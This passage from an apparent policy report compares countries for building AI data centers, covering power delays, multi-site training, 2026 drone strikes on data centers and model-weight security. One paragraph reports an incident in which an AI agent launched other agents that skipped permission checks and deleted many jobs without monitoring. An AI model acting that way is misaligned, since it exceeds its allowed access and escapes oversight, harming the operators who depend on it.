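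The ranking of countries is less certain than the ranking of costs. The researchers assume that a chip earns the same everywhere, but in their model 5% more revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5%, so a revenue difference of about 2% would cancel the UAE's 3.5% lead over the United States. When they compared cloud prices for an older generation of chips in January 2026, most countries were within a 10% band, but prices in South Korea were 23% higher. If those prices last, South Korea could be a good place to build despite its long delays, at least for inference.

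The model also covers the addition of a single moderate-sized site. It cannot show how many such sites a country has room for, and 100 megawatts is no longer enough for frontier training.

*Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, a separate comparison by the AI policy research center GovAI, estimates that a 100-megawatt site costs about the same in total in the United States and the UAE. This supports the finding that, leaving time aside, costs differ little between the two countries. The comparison does not test whether one country builds faster, because it leaves out differences in grid connection time and nobody had yet built a site that large in the UAE.

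### How long it takes to get power

Time to power is the time from a data center's approval until its first chips are running. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate it at about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The German grid is among the most congested in Europe, and some developers are reportedly moving to Belgium. A grid connection takes roughly three years in Scotland and can take five or more elsewhere in the United Kingdom.

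The American figure has the most evidence behind it. In a sample of 20 large projects from Epoch AI's database, those generating their own power took 13 months on average, and those relying on the grid took 25. The researchers raised these figures to 18 and 30 months, which average 24, partly because queues are growing and partly because the database may overrepresent unusually fast projects. For other countries they relied on a few comparable projects and their own judgment. The two-month gap between the UAE and the United States is too small to mean much, but the 18-month gap between the United States and Germany is probably real.

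In the default case, the UAE ranks first, the United States second and Germany last. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. If they took nine months less, the United States would overtake the UAE. If India built a year faster, it would rise from fifth to second.

The default case leaves out the war with Iran, so the researchers added two scenarios for the UAE:

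- In a short war, construction takes six months longer, costs other than chips and servers rise 10%, and war insurance costs 0.5% of the capital invested each year. An Emirati site is then worth 1.7% less than an American one.
- In a prolonged war, construction takes a year longer, the same costs rise 20%, and insurance costs 1% a year. The UAE falls to sixth place, 7.8% behind the United States.

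An 18-month delay alone would drop the UAE only to fourth place, so the higher costs and insurance in the second scenario hurt its ranking more than another six months of delay would. At Soliman's price of $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, a 100-megawatt site costs $3 billion to $5 billion. A 1% insurance premium would therefore cost $30 million to $50 million a year, or $360 million to $600 million over twelve years before discounting, about as much as a one-year delay costs an American site.

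Even the prolonged-war scenario may be too mild. By one estimate, insurers in the Gulf were charging $5 million for $100 million of war coverage after the fighting began, five times the rate in that scenario, although such prices may not last.

### What slows construction in the United States

The average wait to connect a new power plant to the American grid was five years in 2023, up from less than two between 2000 and 2007. The grid also needs large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances. These now take more than two years, and sometimes five, to arrive in North America, up from one before the pandemic. American utilities built about 700 miles of new transmission lines a year between 2017 and 2021, down from 2,000 miles a year between 2012 and 2016.

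Rules explain part of the delay. Texas connects new projects in two to three years, compared with five to seven in most of the country, because it lets power plants connect before transmission upgrades are finished and cuts their output when the lines are overloaded. In Indiana, officials handled construction and air quality permits for Amazon's New Carlisle site at the same time, and the site had nearly 500 megawatts running within 18 months.

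Many developers avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating power on site, usually with gas turbines. xAI's Colossus in Tennessee uses about 460 megawatts of them, and by one count about 30% of planned American data centers expect to use on-site power. The Carnegie Endowment paper argues that without this option, American projects would take about as long as German ones. But large turbines now take two to three years or more to arrive, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, is sold out through 2028. On-site power also costs more than grid power in most markets and is hard to scale beyond several hundred megawatts.

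The next constraint is who pays for the power. PJM Interconnection runs the power market for 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. It holds auctions up to three years in advance to pay power plants to be available, so a forecast of new data centers can raise bills before anyone builds them. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) reports that when PJM's independent market monitor recalculated the 2027–28 auction without data centers, the cost fell by $6.5 billion, or about 40%. Data centers that were not yet running accounted for $6.2 billion of that.

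The $6.5 billion is about $97 per person in the region, though businesses pay part of it. The monitor's calculation mostly holds the supply of power fixed, so it does not prove that data centers alone caused the high prices. Demand forecasts are also too high because developers apply to several utilities for the same project. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite industry insiders who say that two-thirds of data center power requests disappear when developers have to pay to stay in line.

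In March the largest technology companies signed a White House pledge to pay the full cost of the power infrastructure they need. Sofi points out that no single institution can enforce the pledge. Federal regulators oversee wholesale markets, while states mostly control retail rates and local distribution.

In April President Trump issued two determinations under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industrial production for national defense. According to Sofi, one treated the strained grid as a growing threat to national security, and the other attributed delays in large energy projects to slow regulators, market barriers and financial risk. Both rely on Section 303, which lets the government support production by buying goods or promising to buy them. The government can use this section to order transformers, but it can't use it to make a state approve a data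 center.

Less than three months later, New York paused new data centers above 50 megawatts for a year. Governor Kathy Hochul issued the order on July 14, when projects seeking more than 12 gigawatts were waiting for grid connections in the state. By then, fourteen state legislatures had considered restrictions, according to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026). Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it. By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026).

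In the November midterms, voters favored tighter controls on data centers in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures decided by the day after the election, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). Memphis, home of Colossus, already had a temporary pause and is drafting permanent rules.

Local data center bans have stopped little so far. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that they have held up 2.3 gigawatts of capacity, about 6% of the 38 gigawatts that companies expect to open in 2027. Developers can still move to a friendlier county. The figure predates the November votes and excludes projects that companies never proposed because they expected a refusal. Estimates of time to power also miss much of this resistance, because they start after a project has its land permits.

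A determined federal government could probably still power one enormous site. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* considers a national project that uses the Defense Production Act to take electricity from existing plants. Expanding a planned site to 7.4 gigawatts would take about 2% of generating capacity in Texas or 6% in Pennsylvania, so the supply of chips would limit the project before power did. Powering the whole industry year after year would be much harder than powering one emergency project.

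### How much of the growth one country could host

Forecasters expect the world's AI data centers to draw 100 gigawatts by about 2030. To keep its present 72% share, the United States would then need roughly 72 gigawatts, including the sites it already runs. The grid may have that much to spare. Power companies build for the few hours when demand is highest, so many plants sit idle most of the year. In a 2025 study, Norris and colleagues found that the grid could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centers if those centers cut back their use for about 22 hours a year.

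Europe 2031's forecast implies roughly 250 gigawatts in the United States by 2031, which would be much harder to meet. That is a fifth of the generating capacity on the American grid today, and 76 gigawatts of spare power would cover less than a third of it. The United States can probably host most of the growth in compute for the next few years if local politics allow, but keeping its share into the 2030s if growth continues at that pace would require building power plants much faster than it has this century.

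Spare power is also scattered. The most that Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* found at a single gas plant was about 800 megawatts, in Maryland. A company that wants several gigawatts for one training run must either wait for new power plants and transmission lines or connect several sites.

### Why the chips must exchange updates

In each training step, the chips process a batch of data and compute a gradient, the direction in which to change each of the model's weights to reduce its errors. When several sites train a model together, each usually keeps a full copy of it and processes part of the batch. The sites then average their gradients and make the same change to every copy. If they stopped doing this, the copies would diverge into separate models, each weaker than the one the sites could train together.

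The time spent on this exchange is easy to estimate:

time per step = 8 × P × b / (B × H)

Here P is the number of parameters (the weights), b is the number of bytes sent for each, B is the speed of the link in bits per second, and H is the number of steps between exchanges. The 8 converts bytes to bits. A model with 2 trillion parameters at 2 bytes each requires sending 4 terabytes, which takes 32 seconds over a link of 1 terabit per second. If the chips compute each step in 5 seconds and then wait for an exchange after every step, they are idle 86% of the time.

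If the sites exchange data every 100 steps, the average transfer time falls to 0.32 seconds a step, and the chips are idle about 6% of the time. A link 100 times faster would have the same effect. Sending each number in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the transfer time by another three quarters.

Distance itself matters little. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of optical fiber, so 10,000 kilometers adds only a twentieth of a second. Sending enough data is harder, so companies either build very fast private links or exchange data less often.

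### Fast links between large sites

Microsoft uses fast private fiber to connect its Fairwater data center in Atlanta, which had about 769,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate, to a sister site in Wisconsin so that both can work on the same training job. According to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the company has 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber and put the sites so far apart because of land and power. NVIDIA has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart, with roughly 1,500 chips in each. Training ran at more than 96% of the speed of a single site.

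Epoch AI has analyzed a much larger hypothetical case. The plan puts data centers next to 23 American gas plants, between Illinois, Philadelphia and Georgia, and connects them with 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Together the data centers would draw 10 gigawatts and train a model with 72 trillion parameters. Each training step would take about 5 seconds, and the data centers would exchange data in about 0.22 seconds over a link of 6 petabits (6,000 terabits) per second. Even if the chips waited for every exchange, a 100-day training run would take at most five days longer. The fiber and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

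When a training run spans several sites, data arriving from another site can collide with local traffic, and the congestion signal reaches the sender too late for it to slow down. *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* (Scazzariello, Rotman and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing the overflow in spare memory until the congestion clears, which shortened training steps by up to 14% in tests. A single campus avoids this problem, has fewer links that can fail, and needs no permits for cables across several states. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to fill the largest sites they can get and connect distant ones only when they have to.

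### Fewer exchanges over ordinary links

The main method for exchanging updates less often is DiLoCo, which Google researchers introduced in 2023. Each site trains alone for many steps and then sends only the total change in its weights. A central computer averages the changes and sends back the new weights. The sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which makes training less efficient. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), in earlier tests, using eight sites instead of one wasted about a third of the compute.

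The newest version seems to have removed most of that loss, at least for small models. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, divide the weights into 24 parts and exchange one part at each step, so the link carries a small, steady flow. No group of chips waits for the others, and if one fails, the rest continue. In simulations with a 5-billion-parameter model, keeping two sites busy 90% of the time took 104 gigabits per second with ordinary training and 1.7 with the new method.

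They then trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight groups of chips spread across the United States. Training ran about as fast as with all the chips in one place. Google DeepMind (2026) puts the links at only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which ordinary connections between data centers can reach, and the run was more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same links. That comparison overstates the method's advantage, because a company planning a large conventional run would buy much faster links, as Microsoft did.

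In separate tests with a 9-billion-parameter model, the new method scored 68.0 on text benchmarks, compared with 67.8 for ordinary training. On images, it scored 55.3, compared with 56.2 for ordinary training.

Two other recent runs spanned longer distances or used less reliable computers. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model trained over ordinary internet connections by participants who could join without permission. The model is seven times the size of those in the intercontinental runs that Ansari reviewed. Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues connected public supercomputers in the Netherlands, Finland and Tennessee (*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, 2026).

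| Run | Parameters | Where the chips were | Compared with training at one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 340 billion | Two sites, about 1,000 km apart | Over 96% of the speed |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Many participants on the internet | Broadly competitive with models of similar size |
| Douillard and colleagues | 12 billion | Eight groups in four American regions | About the same speed |
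| Palanciyan and colleagues | 0.6 billion | Three sites, up to 7,400 km apart | Perplexity of 34.7 against 28.2 |

The transatlantic model was about 23% worse on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. For part of that run, the Dutch machine was training alone. Each exchange between the sites took about 110 seconds, however long they had trained since the last one. Exchanges took up 32% of the total time when they happened every 100 steps and 5.7% when they happened every 1,000, but less frequent exchanges let the copies of the model drift further apart. Palanciyan and colleagues conclude that joining sites is useful for researchers who cannot get enough time on one machine, but does not yet compete with a single large machine.

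It is still uncertain how far the exchanges can shrink. In simulations with a tiny model, *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) found that 5 bits per number were enough and that a site could miss 2% of the exchanges with little harm. Douillard and colleagues got good results with 4 bits on a 2-billion-parameter model, but 2 bits raised its error by 32%. Nobody has published a test of these methods on a model with trillions of parameters. The largest internet-based runs that Epoch AI counted in 2025 used about one-thousandth of the compute of frontier runs, so for now they matter mainly to smaller developers and to treaty inspectors, who would find them harder to detect than a private fiber network.

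### Training across borders

These methods work the same way across a national border, but an ocean makes a difference. The link in Epoch AI's plan would carry 30 times as much as MAREA, a large cable under the Atlantic. Exchanging data only every 100 steps would cut the requirement to about 60 terabits per second, less than a third of the cable's capacity. Canada and the United States, or several European countries, could connect sites by land and exchange data at every step, while a joint American and European run would need the less frequent exchanges, which are less proven.

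The evidence on training across multiple sites weakens one objection to jointly owned compute. Spreading the chips over several member states would make the largest training runs harder, but on Epoch AI's figures the extra cost is small compared with the cost of the data centers. A joint project could also survive a member's departure. In one of Palanciyan and colleagues' runs, sites left four times, and the others took over the unfinished data without losing or repeating any. The members would still have to trust one another with the model, since each site holds a full copy of the weights.

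Splitting training across sites can both help and hinder onshoring. American companies can use it to draw on scattered power at home, which reduces their need for foreign sites, but governments can no longer assume that training must happen in one place under one government's laws. The current networks are mostly American because the companies building them already have land, fiber and customers in the United States. The networks could extend to Canada if power there became easier to get.

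### What can move and what sometimes must

Training still gains the most from concentration, but one growing part of it is easy to move to other sites. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to favor the better ones. Producing the attempts is a form of inference, and the chips doing it can use a slightly outdated copy of the model. According to Epoch AI, when INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, was trained this way over the internet, the machines producing attempts used four times as much compute as those adjusting its weights.

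Training chips and the chips that produce attempts can be in separate data centers with little delay. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a test of this arrangement. With an existing method, every chip producing attempts waited 7.8 seconds for each new copy of the weights. With the new system, only the first two waited, for 2.5 seconds, and the rest copied the weights from them over the local network.

Inference for users is even easier to spread over many sites. The Carnegie model applies better to these sites than to frontier training, because 100 megawatts is a useful size for serving a region.

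Some inference has to run near its users. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to cross 1,000 kilometers of fiber and return. If a factory robot must have an answer within 20 milliseconds, the data center can be at most 2,000 kilometers away, and it must be closer once the model's computing time is included. A data center in Frankfurt could serve much of Europe within that limit, but one in Virginia could not.

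Privacy laws keep some inference inside a country, but copyright law can push training abroad, because developers may avoid countries that restrict the use of copyrighted works. A country could therefore have plenty of compute for serving its own people but none for training the models they use.

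## Physical attacks on data centers

Splitting compute among several sites affects how soon it gets electricity and how much of it an enemy can destroy. Armed forces attacked large commercial data centers in two wars in 2026. Iranian drones hit Amazon sites in the Gulf in March, and Russia and Ukraine struck each other's data centers in September and October.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS) groups its data centers into regions and divides each region into availability zones. The zones are physically separate so that one can take over when another has a fire or a power failure, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. The UAE region had three zones.

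According to the public event log of AWS (2026), drones hit one of its three UAE zones on the afternoon of March 1 and started a fire. Firefighters cut the power and the backup generators while they put it out. The other two zones took over most of the work, and Amazon's main storage service kept running normally. About 17 hours later, on March 2, a second UAE zone failed, and a zone in Bahrain failed within minutes. A drone had struck near the Bahrain building and done enough damage to cut the power.

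Amazon had designed its storage service to survive the loss of one zone. With two down, customers could not reliably save or retrieve files, and they could not start new servers anywhere in the region. The disruption extended to Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's customers use AI models. Amazon's estimate of the repair time kept growing:

- On March 1, it expected repairs to take several hours.
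- On March 2, it expected them to take at least a day.
- On April 30, it expected them to take several months.
- On September 15, it concluded that it could not restore anything stored only in the first UAE zone or only in the Bahrain region.

Bahrain fared worse because a second zone there failed in April. By September, Amazon also listed the third UAE zone, which had kept running in March, as affected. Amazon was working on replacing the equipment in the UAE but gave no reopening date. It promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027.

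By then most customers were running again in other regions, using backups or data they had copied out in time. Companies whose only copy was in Bahrain lost their data.

Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed responsibility for the strikes on Amazon's data centers and said it had attacked the company for supporting the US military, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. *Data Center Warfare*, an article from the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, reports that another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai a month later, and that Iran then declared 18 technology companies legitimate targets.

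### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex

In late September 2026, Russian strikes damaged at least six Ukrainian data centers, which Moscow claimed were supporting Ukraine's armed forces. Ukraine retaliated against Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. "We always respond in kind," President Volodymyr Zelensky told reporters (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*).

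Ukrainian drones hit Yandex data centers in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, on the night of October 7, in the Kaluga region on October 9, and near Vladimir that weekend. The Sasovo and Vladimir centers shut down completely, and the Kaluga center lost part of its equipment. Data centers had not been part of Ukraine's air campaign before, according to *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026). By October 23, drones had also hit a data center belonging to Sber, Russia's largest bank, and a server farm of the social network VKontakte. Experts expected restoration to take months or years, according to *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (Euronews, 2026).

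Yandex coped with the first strike, at Sasovo, much better than with the third, at Vladimir. After Sasovo, it moved work to its other sites, although its network connectivity fell to about 70% of normal (Antoniuk, 2026, *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*). After Vladimir, with three of its six data centers damaged, it advised customers not to rely only on switching between parts of its own cloud, and three competitors agreed to help those customers move. Yandex also changed its terms of service to exclude liability for drone strikes, which could leave customers with more of the loss.

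The three sites house the supercomputers on which Yandex trains AI models. Yandex has not disclosed whether the drones damaged them. The supercomputers use Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100, and Russia could not easily replace these American-designed chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. The three sites have a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts, roughly a tenth that of Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana. No other known attack has come as close to AI training, but the machines were small and old by frontier standards.

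### Why data centers are hard to defend

According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, data centers are vulnerable because they are very large, cannot move, and have systems that depend on one another. Unlike bombers, which an air force can fly to a safer base when a threat appears, a data center stays in place, usually above ground and hard to hide.

Much of the equipment that keeps the chips running is also exposed. Cooling units, generators and turbines are visible in satellite images, and sites are easier to find because they have to be near good supplies of energy and water. *When war reaches cloud, AI becomes target*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, adds that data centers are usually near cities, so attacks put residents at risk.

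By disabling the cooling, transformers or generators, an attacker can take a large cluster offline without destroying the chips, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Amazon's experience in the Gulf supports this, since much of the trouble there came from lost power and from the water used to fight fires.

Repairs can be slow even with ample funding. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) notes that transformers, specialized metals and high-purity optics come through global supply chains and are slow to replace. Waits for large transformers are already long in peacetime.

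### What an attack on a training cluster would cost

No one is known to have attacked a frontier training cluster, so the consequences must be inferred. The model would be the easiest part to protect. A link of 5 gigabits per second can copy the 4 terabytes of weights in a 2-trillion-parameter model to another site in under two hours. A full record of a training run is several times larger but still practical to copy. A developer that saved copies elsewhere every day would lose at most about a day of training progress, unlike the Amazon customers whose only copy of their data was in Bahrain.

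The computing capacity would be much harder to replace. After the first strike in the UAE, Amazon warned of delays in the undamaged zones because so many customers were moving there. Those customers mostly needed ordinary servers, but a developer that lost a campus the size of New Carlisle, with AI chips equivalent to 700,000 H100s, would have to replace those chips in a market with few to spare. The big cloud companies could probably free up enough chips by taking capacity from other customers, but nobody has tried this on such a scale.

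Whether and how quickly the hardware could be replaced would depend on the buyer. Such a campus holds the equivalent of about 11 days of Nvidia's expected 2026 output, so an American company might receive replacement chips within weeks if Nvidia gave it priority, but wait much longer for buildings and power equipment. Russia cannot legally buy the chips. An ally would have more access than Russia but less than an American company, because even a government that owned its compute might need an American export license when American companies also wanted the chips.

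### The redesign of the Abu Dhabi campus

In September, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE government was revising its plan for a 5-gigawatt campus covering 10 square miles of Abu Dhabi. Four of them said the project would probably become a network of data centers across the country (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026).

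Iran's armed forces singled out the project in April, when they issued a video with a map of what they claimed was the site of Stargate UAE, the campus's first phase. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war.

The first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion, is expected to go ahead there with some added protection, and its first 200 megawatts are due this year. For the project as a whole, officials are considering:

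- interceptors for drones and missiles, and electronic jamming;
- blast-resistant concrete;
- backup power and cooling;
- underground construction, with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains.

Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final plan or how the changes would affect the cost and schedule. G42 said work was progressing as planned and the details were under continuous review.

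Brookings doubts that such measures are enough. They are costly and may not reliably stop long attacks by swarms of cheap drones or protect the power supply outside the fence. Building underground would still leave cooling equipment and power lines exposed. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a 1-gigawatt cluster inside a mountain would have to send about a gigawatt of heat to the surface.

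Putting the computing equipment under a mountain could still protect most of the investment. Such equipment usually makes up 80% of the cost, which would be about $24 billion of the first phase's $30 billion. If it survived, a strike on the cooling plant would cause an outage, perhaps a long one, instead of a total loss. But the UAE's mountains are in the north and northeast, and those in Ras Al Khaimah are closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is.

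Supporters of the Gulf projects can answer that investors have not left. According to the Modern War Institute article, money is still flowing to Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments are committing to multi-gigawatt sites. The Tony Blair Institute's *Iran's Attacks on Digital Infrastructure* describes AI companies as poised to invest billions more in the region. The United States announced its chip agreement with Qatar in November, eight months after the strikes.

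Demand is one reason investment has continued. Justin Copie, the head of an Amazon partner company, told Haranas that people underestimate how scarce computing capacity is, and buyers who cannot get it elsewhere will accept some risk. But continued investment is weak evidence that the sites are safe. Much of the money belongs to Gulf governments, which want data centers at home for their own reasons. Private investors can insure their buildings at wartime prices and charge customers more. Neither group bears the harm to the United States of losing compute during a war, so their willingness to build does not settle whether Washington should want frontier clusters there.

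### Spreading sites within one country

Splitting the campus would reduce the loss from any one strike, but how much it would help depends on how many strikes the attacker can make. The table compares one 5-gigawatt site with five 1-gigawatt sites, assuming that each attempt to disable a site succeeds 20% of the time, independently of the others.

| Illustrative result | One 5-gigawatt site | Five 1-gigawatt sites |
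|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing at least one site, if the attacker tries them all | 20% | 67% |
| Chance of losing everything | 20% | 0.03% |
| Average loss, if the attacker tries them all | 1 gigawatt | 1 gigawatt |
| Average loss, if the attacker can try only one | 1 gigawatt | 0.2 gigawatts |

Spreading compute across five sites nearly removes the risk of losing all of it to an enemy with many drones, but makes losing some of it much more likely. If the enemy can make only one attempt, spreading the compute cuts the average loss by four fifths. However, the defender then has five sites to guard instead of one, and each attempt becomes more likely to succeed if the same interceptors have to be divided among them.

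Attacks on different sites are not independent, because one campaign can hit several sites in quick succession. Amazon lost two of its three UAE zones in 17 hours, and Yandex had damage at half its data centers within about four days. Both companies had designed their backup systems to handle the loss of one site, and both systems worked until a second or third site failed. Iran can reach every part of the UAE, so dividing the campus within the country would leave all of it in range.

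Spreading out the sites would slow training only a little, since companies can already train one model across data centers hundreds of kilometers apart. The fiber between them would need protection too, although a cut cable is much cheaper to repair than a burned data hall.

### Spreading sites across countries

Spreading compute across several countries can put some of it out of an enemy's range. To knock out most of a company's compute, an enemy would also have to attack every country hosting a large share of it, and those countries' allies might join the fight. A strike on a data center in Norway or Finland, for example, would be an attack on a NATO member.

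An enemy that only wanted to hurt or warn the United States could choose the least defended host country. Iran could reach Amazon's data centers in the Gulf far more easily than any in Virginia. The strikes disrupted banks and payment platforms in the region, so they also harmed the host countries' residents.

No agreement with the host government can guarantee a data center's physical safety. Brookings warns that if costly training clusters became concentrated abroad, the United States might take on new commitments to defend them, as it has an interest in defending Taiwan's chip factories.

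The Modern War Institute article considers Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore where American and Chinese companies are both building data centers. China is unlikely to attack Malaysia, but in a regional war it might use diplomatic pressure to deny American companies access to their data centers there. New sites in southern Taiwan could give an invading army something valuable to seize.

Backups in other regions saved most of Amazon's customers, and big cloud companies can move work between continents. The laws that many governments want for the sake of sovereignty can limit both. Amazon told customers to choose a new region that complied with their data residency rules, but a company that may not store data abroad cannot keep its backup there. The Lowy Institute adds that cloud companies lose the advantage of moving work between continents when governments have built classified military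 systems deeply into commercial clouds.

The military connection also makes civilian sites more likely targets. Iran and Russia both justified their strikes by saying that the data centers served an enemy's armed forces. The law of war requires states to take feasible precautions to protect civilians from attacks. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), discusses whether this requires keeping civilian and military data centers physically apart. Separation would give hosts a better claim to protection, but it would be hard to arrange on a commercial cloud where many customers share the same machines.

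National ownership makes backup harder for small countries, because a government with one public cluster has nowhere to move its work if an enemy hits that cluster. Joint ownership would help if each member reserved some capacity for the others and their laws allowed the data to move. The Tony Blair Institute makes a similar case for technological alliances, arguing that fires, natural disasters and cyberattacks can also shut down a data center in any region.

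### The American mainland

Supporters of onshoring can point out that oceans separate the United States from its main rivals. The Modern War Institute article accepts that placing data centers inside the United States or China protects them from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks". One reason is that such an attack risks a nuclear response.

CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, by Emily Harding, calls for an American policy that deters attacks on data. In the wars of 2026, fear of retaliation did not protect data centers once the countries were fighting. Iran struck after American and Israeli attacks had begun, and Russia hit Ukrainian data centers even though Ukraine could hit back. These wars are poor evidence of whether deterrence would prevent a first attack on data centers in Ohio or Texas. Iran's latest threat was also tied to an existing war. In October its security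 chief warned that data centers and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed.

About 72% of the world's AI compute is in the United States, but it is spread across many sites. The largest, Colossus 2, would have about 3% of the world's deployed compute as of July if it reached xAI's target size. Losing it would be a disaster for xAI and Anthropic, but at the current growth rate the world adds that much compute in about two weeks. Destroying most American compute would require attacks on dozens of sites.

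Larger campuses would weaken this protection. The Modern War Institute article lists plans for 11 gigawatts at a single site in Texas, 7.2 in Montana and 9 in Utah. If fully built, the Texas site would account for about a tenth of the world's expected AI power demand in 2030. No American onshoring rule limits how much compute a company can put at one domestic site. A government worried about attack could encourage companies to spread sites across several states, which would keep the compute under one country's laws and defenses.

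For now, the chance of a drone attack on an American data center is "extremely low but not impossible", according to Network World's *War in Middle East raises concerns about physical data center security* (2026). Operators cannot legally put missile batteries around their buildings, so missile defense would be the government's job.

Distance does not protect data centers from attackers already in the country. In April, Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reported that someone had fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis official who backed a local data center. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) recommends that Congress replace the current mix of state and industry rules with a single federal framework that covers physical attacks on data centers.

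## Theft, sabotage and cyberattack

A thief can copy an AI model without interrupting the data center that runs it, and the owner may never find out. Spreading compute across more sites limits what one missile can destroy, but every extra site that holds a model is another place to steal it from.

### What an attacker could want

Model weights are the most compact target. Whoever copies them gets the result of a training run without paying for it and can strip out the safeguards. The thief has to reach a machine that holds a copy, so the location of the clusters that train and serve the model matters. But according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, AI developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, a practice they will probably scale back.

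The security of research secrets depends much less on the cluster's location. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes 44 ways to steal the methods that make AI systems better. These methods exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a short conversation can give one away. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 analysis of the labs' defenses, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took information about the company's technology. An onshoring mandate for chips does not provide the main protection, compartmentalization, which means that few people ever know a whole method. Nor does it restrict remote work and travel, which a company might also have to do to protect its methods against the most capable states.

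An attacker who wants computing time usually needs a stolen account or key, which works from anywhere. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors at its data-labeling suppliers had exploited a flaw to get a key to several models. They could access Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, for about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, but nobody took any weights.

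A company can also copy much of a model's ability by training its own model on that model's answers, a method called distillation. In a joint advisory of September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuse six Chinese companies of doing this through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The companies used ordinary subscriptions, cloud providers and resellers who hid their identity, so moving the servers from Malaysia to Virginia would not have stopped the requests.

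Disruption can come over a network or from someone inside the building. The target may be the power and cooling, the chips' software, or the training run itself, which an attacker could corrupt so that the finished model misbehaves. An accident at Anthropic shows how hard subtle sabotage would be to notice. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started others that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. No monitoring covered these agents, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), in which the security blog rud.is summarizes the company's report. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone, but a small change to a training run might have left no visible sign.

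### How well the leading laboratories protect their weights

A 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) for model weights, each matched to a stronger class of attacker than the last. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways of attacking weights.

| Level | Attackers that the system can probably stop |
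|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it protects the weights of its strongest models against most non-state attackers, such as criminal groups and corporate spies. It did not claim to stop states that target it specifically, or insiders with continuing access to the systems that process weights. By August, according to rud.is, Anthropic was also saying that no frontier developer could stop such states.

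Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) bases its security standards on how dangerous a model's abilities are. For models that could help people do serious harm, the standard is "Security Level 2+". According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, this level adds defenses against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's second level. Google can also judge its security adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models, so it could accept weak security if the rest of the industry did too.

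GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's first model to reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. The model's *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) describes stricter isolation and encryption of its saved copies, but gives no RAND security level.

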